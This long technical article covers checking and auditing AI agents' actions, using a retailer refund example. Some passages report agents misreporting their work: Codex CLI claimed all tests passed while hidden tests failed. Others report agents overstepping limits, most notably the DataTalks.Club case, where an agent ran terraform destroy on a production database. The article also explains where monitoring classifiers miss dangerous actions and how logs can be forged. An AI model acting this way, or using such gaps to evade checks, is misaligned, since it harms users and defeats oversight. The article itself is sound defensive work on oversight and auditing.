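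All six false alarms came from legitimate database queries that contained the word OR. An agent that writes reports from a database might have a false alarm rate far above 1.2%, while a refund agent that writes no queries might cause almost no false alarms. Yuan and colleagues suggest an override for the affected tool, which would remove many of the false alarms without weakening the rule elsewhere. If the rate stayed at 1.2% and ten of the 100,000 calls were harmful, reviewers would see 120 false alarms for every real one.

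### Tests and second models as validators

A gate's fixed rules produce the same result every time, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down. Validators based on tests, models or people can cover more, but their errors are less predictable.

Tests run mostly before release. For the refund agent, a useful test would put an outdated policy in the document index and check whether the agent still refuses to refund a 45-day-old order. Few teams write such tests. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, compliance, performance and similar requirements. They add that there is no accepted standard for how much agent testing is enough.

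An agent's own tests give even less assurance. In 11 of the 36 steps that Codex CLI completed with Dhuri's rules file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests did pass, because they were based on the same misreading of the task as its code.

A second model can judge cases that no rule anticipates. Anthropic uses one in Claude Code's auto mode, where a model instead of the user decides whether to approve each risky command. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged cases. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that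 got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised that a command was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

This classifier's reported miss rate varies widely between tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 11% of a set of clearly dangerous commands. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that found a miss rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 19.8% on requests that varied in how specific they were and how much damage they could do. That summary is second-hand, but the gap is large enough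 that a company should test a checking model on its own agent's work before relying on any published rate.

The company should also repeat the test when it upgrades the agent, because the upgrade can make an unchanged validator less reliable. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared three models' verdicts on code patches with the results of running the code. The more capable the agent, the more often the models accepted its failed patches, perhaps because better agents make more convincing mistakes. Correcting comparisons for the error rates measured on an agent's previous version raised their average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

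### Errors that the agent and the checker share

The usual argument for a second check is that two independent checks rarely fail together. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 refunds wrong. If the validator's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes and it misses one error in ten, five wrong refunds get through. If it tends to fail on the same cases as the agent and misses half the errors, 25 get through.

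Models tend to fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, so buying the validator from another provider helps less than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of model built to make decisions.

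In the refund case, the choice of model made no difference because the validator relied on the same outdated document as the agent and had no independent source for the current window. A better model would have confirmed the error given that document, but the simple date test in the pseudocode would have caught it.

Anthropic makes its checking model more independent by withholding some evidence from it. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools returned. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the checker toward a bad decision, and makes it harder for an attacker's planted text to reach the checker. But the checker can't determine whether an identifier in a command came from a database or the agent made it up. At the retailer, it would receive a customer's request for a refund and a call paying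 one, and would have no basis for blocking the call unless someone also gave it the current policy.

### Human approval and fatigue

People can notice things that neither a rule nor a model was set up to detect, but they become less attentive as they review more prompts. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code and, partway through each session, saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission prompt. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have cared less than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic check does better.

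Code reviewers also seem to approve agents' work more readily over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over that period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study didn't measure its quality directly. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking any reviewer's long runs of approvals.

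*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that more approval requests can make an agent less safe. A reviewer may read each of the first five requests but is likely to approve the 300th without reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide.

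Better information would help with that second problem. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that shows the approver what a command does as well as its text. In one case, a command did the database migration the user had asked for but also deleted three tables. The system's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was reason enough to stop the command. The person who approves large refunds likewise needs to see the order date and the current refund window, taken from the retailer's systems. If the screen showed only the agent's statement that the order was "within the refund window", even a careful approver could not find the error.

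Asking users to approve a whole plan also saves their attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans over taste as much as danger, but the figures suggest that people read the plans.

### Who writes the rule and who answers for it

The retailer could assign the work as follows.

| Duty | Owner | Limit on that owner |
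|---|---|---|
| Write the refund rule | Head of customer policy; finance supplies the $500 limit | Cannot change the gate's software |
| Run the gate | Platform team | Cannot change a rule alone |
| Grant an exception | Duty manager in customer policy | One order at a time, never at their own request |
| Answer for a false pass | Head of customer policy if the rule was incomplete; platform team if the gate skipped or misapplied it | Must sample refunds that the gate allowed |

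The head of customer policy owns the whole rule because the original failure arose between finance and customer policy. That one person now has to confirm that the software rule matches the written policy, and to update the software rule on the day the policy changes.

Exceptions need an owner because people who can grant their own exceptions tend to make them very broad. Anthropic reports that nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created standing permissions for shell commands by June 2026. Most of those permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. At the retailer, a customer who missed the deadline because of a hospital stay may deserve a refund, and the duty manager can approve one for that order and give a reason. The exception expires once the agent has used it. If the duty manager keeps granting the same exception, the head of customer policy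 should change the rule.

A false pass is a wrong call that a check let through. Answering for one means having to find it and repair the check. Whether an investigator should attribute the failure itself to that check is a separate question. The $480 refund was a false pass under an incomplete rule, so the head of customer policy would answer for it. If a person had approved the refund, that person should answer for it only if the screen showed the facts they needed. Otherwise, whoever designed the approval step should answer for it.

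False passes raise no alarm, so the owner has to look for them. One method is to draw 200 allowed refunds at random each month and check them by hand against the order system. If all 200 are correct, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. An agent that pays 10,000 refunds a month could still make up to 150 mistakes at that rate, and a larger sample would narrow the range.

Separation of duties, the principle that nobody approves their own request, applies to the gate's rules too. Delay is a strong objection to having a second person approve every call, but a much weaker one to having them approve rule changes. Two people can spend half an hour on a new refund rule, and the gate will then apply it thousands of times, in milliseconds each time. As with access to tools, anyone on call should be able to tighten a rule alone in an emergency, but loosening one should still take two people.

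A second person should approve individual tool calls when a mistake would be hard to undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends that teams agree which actions may go ahead freely, which need approval and who checks the effects. It also recommends approving actions separately from reviewing code. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* builds this separation into the tools by adding a "propose" version of every tool that performs an action. The agent can then prepare a change at full speed, but something else has to carry it out.

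### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The loss of the DataTalks.Club database shows what can happen when one agent does both. Alexey Grigorev, who founded this online school for data engineers, described the loss in March 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. On February 26, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and lists the ones it manages in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same setup as the school's live platform, against the agent's advice.

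The state file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the agent and told it to delete the duplicates, then copied the old files across for comparison. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let it go ahead.

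The command deleted the school's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of coursework. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required an agent with permission to destroy live systems and no check between its decision and the command. Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, as Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out, and was watching at the time. But Grigorev saw the agent's explanation, which Anthropic withholds from its checking model, rather than a list of what the command would delete. A gate that held every destroy command and displayed that list would have shown Grigorev that the school's database was about to be deleted.

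The agent now only prepares changes, and Grigorev reads every plan and runs the commands by hand. This delays each change, but the delay is small compared with a day offline. The school also has backups outside Terraform's control, a daily test that they can be restored, and deletion protection on the live systems. The person who wants a change still approves it, so a larger organisation should have someone else approve any change that touches live data. Grigorev also notes that a command can switch off deletion protection, so the agent's credential should not permit that.

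## What an audit record must contain

Grigorev was watching when the agent deleted the school's database and could describe what happened. Nobody saw the $480 refund happen, so an investigator who starts when finance finds the error, perhaps weeks later, has only what the retailer recorded at the time.

### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues derive their five conditions, which they call dimensions, from the verdict an auditor has to reach. For a full verdict, the auditor must identify the action, its context, whether the action complied with policy, who was responsible and what protects the evidence. A record can fail any one of these conditions and still meet the other four.

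| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of policy-relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record covers |
| Policy checkability | Can an auditor determine compliance? | Share of rules that the record is sufficient to decide |
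| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete responsibility chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Four-level scale, from records that people can alter undetected to digitally signed ones |

Action recoverability has two measures because a log can list every action and still omit details an auditor needs. Suppose the refund run has five policy-relevant actions (the order lookup, the policy retrieval, the validator's check, the gate's decision and the payment) and an auditor needs four fields about each. A log with an entry for all five scores 1 on coverage. If each entry contains only one of those fields, the tool's name, the log scores 0.25 on fidelity, the average share of necessary fields present in each entry.

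Lifecycle coverage matters most when an agent tries something more than once. A log might show only a normal $480 refund when the agent had first requested $520, been held for approval and tried again with a smaller amount. Nian and colleagues also count how much of the run is missing, because a record that covers 90% of the phases may lack one step or a thousand. Neither measure distinguishes an approval that never took place from one that nobody recorded. The retailer can reduce this ambiguity by writing "approval not required" instead of leaving the field empty.

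A chain of records counts toward responsibility only if it is complete. If the retailer can trace the payment only as far as a shared service account, the payment scores zero, no matter how many links come before that account.

A second measure of policy checkability is the time between a violation and the point when the record is sufficient to establish it. For the refund, this could be almost zero, because the order date and the payment date were both on file as soon as the money left. A good record makes early detection possible, but someone still has to run the check, and finance did not notice the violation until the end of the month.

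### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The framework covers structural rules, which software can check, such as a rule that a tool requires prior approval. Checking a rule against a record can show that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the rule is undecidable from that record. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it needs a field that an auditor cannot recover from the relevant entries.

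Suppose the retailer has four rules for its agent:

1. Refund no order after the refund window has closed.
2. Refund no more than the customer paid.
3. Get a person's approval at $500 and above.
4. Decide only on the current version of the refund policy.

If the record omits the version of the retrieved policy, the first three rules can still be decided from the dates, amounts and approvals. The fourth cannot, so the share of decidable rules falls to 0.75. The fidelity score is still high, at 0.95, because the record contains 19 of the 20 fields in the example above. Logging another 10,000 refunds in the same format would leave the fourth rule undecidable for every one of them. Without a decision on that rule, the retailer cannot tell whether to repair the document index.

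The missing version does no harm if the record contains the same information elsewhere. If the retailer kept the full text sent to the model, the auditor could find the words "60 days" there and match them to the old policy.

The definition is slightly too strict for rules with several conditions. If a rule requires both a recent order and a correct amount, a 45-day-old order violates it even when nobody recorded the amount. When a field is missing, an auditor can't confirm compliance with such a rule but can sometimes still find a violation.

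Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every main measure meets a threshold the deployer chooses, but they give no guidance on choosing it. An average is a poor guide for rules about money. The retailer should list the fields each rule needs and make sure the record contains them all.

### The fields to keep for each step

| Field | In the refund case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
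| Run, step, parent step and time | Step 3 of this run, started by the agent | The order of events |
| Inputs | The customer's message and everything else sent to the model | Whether the model had the right facts |
| Model and prompt versions | The exact model that answered; the version of the standing instructions | Whether a change came before the failure |
| Retrieved documents with versions | Refund policy, superseded version, 60-day window | Whether retrieval or the model went wrong |
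| Decision and its basis | Eligible; 45 days compared with 60; link to the policy passage | Where the wrong choice entered the run |
| Tool arguments and results | Order number, $480, payment reference | What changed outside the agent |
| Gate and validator decisions | Allowed because $480 is under $500; validator passed the decision using the same policy | Which checks ran, and on what evidence |
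| Approvals | Not required; otherwise the approver and what the screen displayed | Whether a person could have caught the error |
| Retries and fallbacks | None; otherwise each attempt and why it ended | Whether the agent worked around a refusal |
| Delegations | None; otherwise who passed on the task and with what limits | Which agent or company to ask next |
| Identity acted for | The customer, the agent's own identity and the credential used | Whose authority the payment relied on |

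A gate's entry should include the rule's version and the values the gate compared, so that an auditor can repeat the test after the refund window has changed.

The link between a decision and its evidence is easy to omit. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the link. If retrieval returned three passages and only one gave a 60-day window, the retailer needs to know which passage the decision depended on.

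### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

Most tracing software builds a trace from spans. A span describes one operation, with its start and end times, its status, a set of named attributes and a reference to the span that started it. These references turn a flat list of events into a tree. The refund might produce this one, in which the times are invented:

```
invoke_agent  refund-agent            4.6 s
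    chat          plan                1.1 s
    execute_tool  find_order          0.2 s
    retrieval     policy-index        0.3 s
    chat          decide              1.2 s
    chat          validate            0.9 s
    execute_tool  refund              0.7 s
```

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software from different vendors a common way to produce and export such data. Its conventions for generative AI define the names and attributes, so one tool can read traces from many agents. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists several coding agents that already export data in this form. According to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026), Anthropic added trace export to its platform for building agents with its models in October 2026.

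OpenTelemetry's conventions cover many of the fields an audit record needs. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that generated the response. The two models can differ, as in the document's examples, where a request names "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". Greptime (2026) lists later additions, including an event for evaluations, conventions for MCP, a retrieval span and an operation for whole workflows.

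The default settings leave out most of what an auditor needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, and tool arguments and results are also optional. Under those defaults, the refund trace would contain the tree above, the model names and the token counts. It would omit the $480, the 45 days and the 60-day policy, and it would show no error because every operation succeeded.

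Even if the retailer opts in, the trace may not identify which version of the refund policy the agent retrieved. Under the convention for retrieved documents, a trace should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If the retailer uses the same identifier for every version of the policy, these fields won't distinguish one version from another. The convention allows additional properties, so the retailer can add a version number.

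The spring 2026 list of standard operations has no entry for a policy gate's decision or a person's approval, so the retailer would have to define its own entries. TinyFish also points out that the agent's identity attributes only show which software ran. A developer needs that information, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised the agent and under what constraints.

These conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by August 21 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The conventions were still in development in October, according to Fngi (2026) in *Day 29｜展望*, who describes those for single model calls as fairly mature and those for cooperating agents as unfinished. Fngi warns that when an update renames an attribute, a dashboard that filters on the old name can silently lose data.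 An automated compliance check could lose data the same way. Fngi recommends treating attribute names as a versioned contract, converting them to one form on export and regularly checking that the expected data still arrives.

Adding this instrumentation to each agent framework takes engineers a lot of time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code and check the resulting data against the conventions, while engineers review the plan and the code.

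### Detecting a failure and finding its origin

An audit record can be good enough to detect a failure but not to locate its cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured this difference using 216 traces with a planted fault and 96 clean ones. Each trace came from a simulated workflow in which an agent system had to update one record, such as an order or a support ticket, and then verify the result.

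The faults resemble the stale refund policy. At a chosen step, the generator replaced a correct reference with one that was valid but wrong for the task, such as an outdated version. Several steps later, another component followed the reference and updated the wrong record without raising an error, and only the final check failed. Zhu and Pu planted the faults themselves, so they knew where each one began. They placed 24 faults at each of nine components, so a random guess at the component would be right about 11% of the time.

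Five models then received several versions of each trace, which differed only in what they left out. The models had to decide whether a fault had occurred and, if so, name the step where it began. The detection score is F1, which falls with both missed faults and false alarms.

| What the model received | Detection (F1) | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|
| Full telemetry | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
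| Metadata, including tool arguments | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |
| Standard fields from OpenTelemetry or OpenInference | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |
| All steps, with their content redacted | 78.9–100% | 0.5% at most |
| Event types, statuses and links only | 82.7–100% | 0% |

OpenInference is a set of tracing conventions for AI applications that builds on OpenTelemetry. When the records used the standard fields of either one, about 99% of the models' answers named the later step where the symptom appeared. In the refund case, that would mean blaming the payment tool for a retrieval error.

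The standard-fields result is a fair warning about records that omit content, as OpenTelemetry's do by default, but it doesn't apply to every use of OpenTelemetry. Zhu and Pu kept only the fields with a direct generic equivalent, which left the two standards with the same set. A company that turns on the optional content attributes would record more.

Zhu and Pu tested which content mattered by dividing the telemetry into seven groups and removing one group at a time from 144 of the fault traces. All five models scored zero without decision content, which in this benchmark means the reference that a component selected, not the model's private reasoning. A company therefore needs to record what the agent chose, but this result is not a reason to store long explanations.

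The zero score is partly due to the test's design. Zhu and Pu built the faults in pairs that differ only in where the wrong reference enters, so the two traces become identical once the decision content is removed. A model that gives the same answer to identical traces can score at most 50%. The models scored lower because 98.1% of their answers named the step that followed the reference instead of the one that selected it.

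Removing provenance, the information that links a reference to the actual record or document, reduced accuracy to between 9% and 66%. A compact record with identities, decisions, provenance and the final check's evidence gave 86.1–100% accuracy, while full telemetry gave 40.3–100% on the same traces. The extra detail about later steps seems to have lowered the weakest model's accuracy. An auditor still needs that detail to check policy, but a company can give a diagnosing model a smaller selection.

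### When two origins fit the same evidence

Zhu and Pu also tested whether models report that the evidence is insufficient. They gave each model pairs of traces whose visible text was identical character for character, but whose faults began at different steps. The only supportable answer was that the evidence did not identify a single origin, and the instructions explicitly allowed that answer.

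No model gave an unsupported answer when the traces contained little information. The models did much worse when the traces were detailed but ambiguous.

| Model | Correct origin, full telemetry | Unsupported answers, plain instruction | Unsupported answers, after ruling out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
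| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

For the last column, the prompt told the model to try to rule out other possible origins before answering. This helped three of the models but had a drawback. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 34% of the cases it could have answered, up from 24.3%.

The retailer would face the same ambiguity if its record didn't show which policy the retrieval step returned. DeepSeek-V4-Pro located most origins when the evidence was complete, but it never abstained on the detailed ambiguous traces. A company that uses a model to read its traces should therefore test the model on some cases where the evidence doesn't support any answer.

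The benchmark is synthetic, and its main results rest on one family of faults. A second set of 144 faults gave similar results, but it came from the same generator. A small pilot of 25 faults, which used only GPT-5.6 Sol, tested a different mechanism in which a component accepts conflicting evidence. Accuracy in the pilot fell from 92% to zero without decision content.

Real failures are much harder to locate than planted ones. Zhu and Pu also ran the five models on 218 traces from TraceElephant, a collection of failures from multi-agent systems. TraceElephant's developers had found that attribution improves when traces include the agents' inputs. With full traces, the models found the decisive step in 9.6–24.3% of cases. When the content was redacted, they found it in none. The accuracy figures from the planted faults therefore greatly overstate what to expect in production, but the models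 needed the content in both settings.

### Storage, secrets and privacy

Cost is a weak objection to full capture for an agent like the retailer's. Suppose the agent makes 100,000 tool calls a day over 20,000 runs. Each run calls the model six times and sends about 8,000 tokens per call, including the standing instructions and the conversation so far. At four bytes per token, that is 192 kilobytes a run. Another 12 kilobytes for metadata brings the total to 204 kilobytes a run, or about 4.1 gigabytes a day.

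| What the retailer keeps | Per run | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 12 KB | 0.24 GB | 88 GB |
| Metadata, and each distinct piece of content once | 32 KB | 0.64 GB | 234 GB |
| Metadata, and the full input to every model call | 204 KB | 4.1 GB | 1.5 TB |

If storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte a month, keeping a full year's records in the most expensive form costs about $30 a month. A monitoring service that indexes the data for search may charge many times more, which is one reason to store the bulky content elsewhere.

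Long-running agents send the earlier conversation again with each call. A coding agent that makes 200 calls, with an average input of 100,000 tokens, sends 80 megabytes in one run, or 1.6 terabytes a day at 20,000 runs. If the input grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, only 0.8 megabytes of each run is new, so storing each piece once reduces the total a hundredfold. The record must still list which pieces went into each call, and in what order, so that an investigator can rebuild exactly what the model received.

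Sampling is a worse way to save money, because it discards evidence at random. If the retailer keeps a random 10% of its traces, the trace of a disputed refund has a 90% chance of being gone. OpenTelemetry recommends that any function for uploading content to a separate store run even when the tracing system drops the span. A company can therefore keep all its evidence while sampling its performance data.

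Privacy is a more serious objection. Customers tell a refund agent about illnesses and family troubles, and the agent's tools return their addresses. A full log puts all of this in one place, where engineers without access to the customer database may be able to read it. Logs can also contain passwords and keys. Keeping the payment credential away from the model, as the allowlist entry requires, also keeps it out of the model's recorded inputs.

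Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data-minimisation rules, such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but haven't shown which of these leave enough evidence for an audit. The results with redacted traces are a reason not to remove content indiscriminately.

For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The retailer can then give its engineers the trace and let only a few investigators read the conversations. The spring 2026 conventions did not yet define a common format for these references, so moving to another tracing tool could break them unless the retailer documents its own format.

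The retailer should keep the order number, dates, amount, policy version and gate decision for every refund, because its rules depend on them. It can replace the card number with a code computed using a secret key, which hides the number but still lets the retailer check that the refund went back to the original card. It can delete the free text of conversations sooner, after 90 days, unless the law requires it to keep them or an investigation is open. Fourteen days would be too short, because finance reconciles refunds only once a month and some of the failures Wu studied went unnoticed for 60 days.

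## Protecting the record and working with missing logs

The retailer's platform team runs the document index that returned the old policy, and probably also runs the log that shows this. If someone on that team changed "60 days" to "30 days" in one log entry, it would look as though retrieval had supplied the current policy and the model had misread it. An audit record therefore needs protection from the people whose mistakes it might reveal, as well as from outside attackers.

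### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade this protection on a four-level scale. The last column below lists the weakness that remains at each level.

| Level | Protection | What an insider may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | An ordinary file or database table | Change anything unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The storage accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | Switch off the restriction, if they administer the storage |
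| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before | Alter an entry and recompute every later fingerprint |
| 3: signed | A digital signature covers each entry or batch | Sign a false version, if they hold the key |

The Aegis gate's log is at level 3. The scale grades the mechanism but not who controls it, so a high level can mislead. If the platform team holds the signing key, a signed log protects the retailer from that team less well than a plain append-only store run by another company. A signature added today also can't show that nobody changed the log yesterday.

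### Altering one entry in a hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, called a hash, that almost always changes if the data changes. Most of these logs use SHA-256, which takes too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous entry's hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts from an agreed value, here 1.

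| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieval returns a 60-day policy | 31 × 1 + 60 = 91 | 91 |
| 2. The gate allows $480 | 31 × 91 + 480 = 3,301 | 310 |
| 3. The payment tool pays $480 | 31 × 310 + 480 = 10,090 | 120 |

Each entry stores its own hash and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes 60 to 30 in entry 1, anyone who recalculates its hash gets 61 instead of the stored 91. If the forger also replaces 91 with 61, entry 1's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2, which is still 91.

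But the forger can also recompute the later hashes. Starting from 61 gives 377 for entry 2 and 203 for entry 3. The chain then passes every check, and only someone who knows that the last hash used to be 120 can detect the change. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because a program can recompute a long chain quickly.

Cutting entries off the end is even easier. If the forger deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, acknowledges that the system's log has both weaknesses. The system's verifier can therefore compare the log with a final hash and an entry count kept elsewhere.

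### Keeping evidence out of the operator's reach

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the final event. It exposed none of the ten forks, in which an operator keeps two consistent histories and can show each to a different person. Once the system published hashes outside the operator's control, it exposed all of them. The rebuilt refund log would be such a fork.

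One way a company can protect its chain from a rebuild is to sign the entries with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check them. This works only if the people who can edit the log don't hold the private key. If the retailer's security team ran the signing service, the platform team could still rewrite the log but couldn't sign the new version.

Time-stamping by an outside service also limits what the person who holds the key can do. The retailer sends its latest hash to an independent service, which returns a dated, signed receipt. If the service received the hash 120 on the day of the refund, nobody can later pass off a chain ending in 203 as that day's record. The retailer sends only the hash, so the service gets no information about customers.

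A second custodian, such as an outside auditor, can hold the hashes or a copy of the whole log. A full copy costs more and exposes more data, but it is the only one of these measures that can replace evidence the retailer has lost.

This protection can be inexpensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median delay of about 48 microseconds per event. They estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, costs $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If each of the retailer's 100,000 daily tool calls produced one event, it would pay $2.30 a day on the low-cost network, and at any time only events from about the last minute and a half would lack outside protection.

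The retailer doesn't need a blockchain, though. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and time-stamping may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already agreed on an auditor. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties that have not agreed on anyone to trust.

Someone also has to compare the hashes, or the tampering goes unnoticed. Crosby and Wallach stressed this in their 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, and their system could handle more than 8,000 such checks a second.

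### An unaltered record may be incomplete or false

A hash chain with an outside copy of its latest hash can show that nobody has altered the entries since that copy was made, but not that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If the index wrongly labels the 60-day policy "current", the chain will preserve that error. An attacker who controls the logging machine can also add false entries that verify, although the earlier ones remain protected.

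A log that passes integrity checks may still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

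Zhao also proves that no test of the agent's own log can solve this problem. In one possible month, the retailer's agent pays 1,000 refunds, all of which follow the policy. In another, it also pays a 1,001st that breaks the policy and is missing from the log. The two logs are identical and the signatures verify in both, so any test that reads only the log must give the same answer for both months. "Every refund complied" is true only of the first month, so the only safe answer is that the log can't show whether every refund complied.

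A violation is easier to prove than compliance. One authenticated record of a refund made outside the window disproves the claim that every refund complied, even if half the log is missing.

Zhao cites a small experiment that fits this argument. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. The log's hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

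Zhao recommends that a second system independently record every kind of consequential action. For refunds, the payment service already does this. The retailer should check each record against the other, because a refund that appears only in the payment service's record suggests that the agent's log is incomplete, and one that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

This comparison would not help with the $480 refund, which appears in both records. The dispute is over the retrieval entry, and only the platform team's software recorded that step. Security could create a second record by running a gateway between the harness and the model that stores a hash of everything the model receives.

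### A log of the model's whole life

An investigator may also need to know what happened before the run, such as who approved the agent's launch. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single hash-chained log for such events.

| Stage | Examples of what the log records |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data sources and licences, filtering, training settings, release decision |
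| Choice of base model | Exact version, restrictions on use, intended purpose, owner |
| Adaptation and evaluation | Versions of training data, prompts, document indexes and tools; test results; approval for release |
| Deployment | What went live, when, for whom and with what settings; who can roll it back |
| Operation | Usage, monitoring results, incidents and repairs |

The log records each human decision, such as an approval, a waiver of a control or a formal statement about data licences, as its own event. The entry gives the person responsible, the reason and the scope. Ojewale and colleagues argue that without these entries, companies have to piece the decisions together from email threads and configuration files.

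In the refund case, such a log could show which version of the document index was live, who approved it and that nobody updated it when the refund window changed. It would not show which passage the retrieval system returned to the model for this customer. Nian and colleagues point out that the log is designed to track the life of a model rather than the run of an agent. It has no event types for tool calls, delegation to other agents, retries, fallbacks or approvals during a run. Its format can be extended, so the retailer could add these event types and use the deployment's identifier to link each run to the decisions behind it.

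In the basic version of Ojewale and colleagues' design, a shortened chain is still valid, so replaying it won't reveal the truncation unless the auditor knows how long the chain should be. Their claim that replay confirms nobody has truncated the log is therefore too strong for that version, though the design allows for signatures and outside time-stamping. Their software is a proof of concept and leaves encryption and access control to the companies that use it.

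### Who may write, read and delete

The agent and the team that runs it have to add entries to the record, but neither should be able to change or remove them. An agent with full access to the log's storage could delete evidence by mistake, as Grigorev's agent deleted the school's backups. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps its checks and its log on a separate machine and gives the agent's software no keys.

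At the retailer, the platform team's software could send entries to an append-only log service run by security. Finance would receive the latest hash and entry count every day. It would keep this copy because security approved the agent's access and may itself come under review. Finance isn't neutral either, since it set the gate's limit, but it would have to collude with security to change the record unnoticed.

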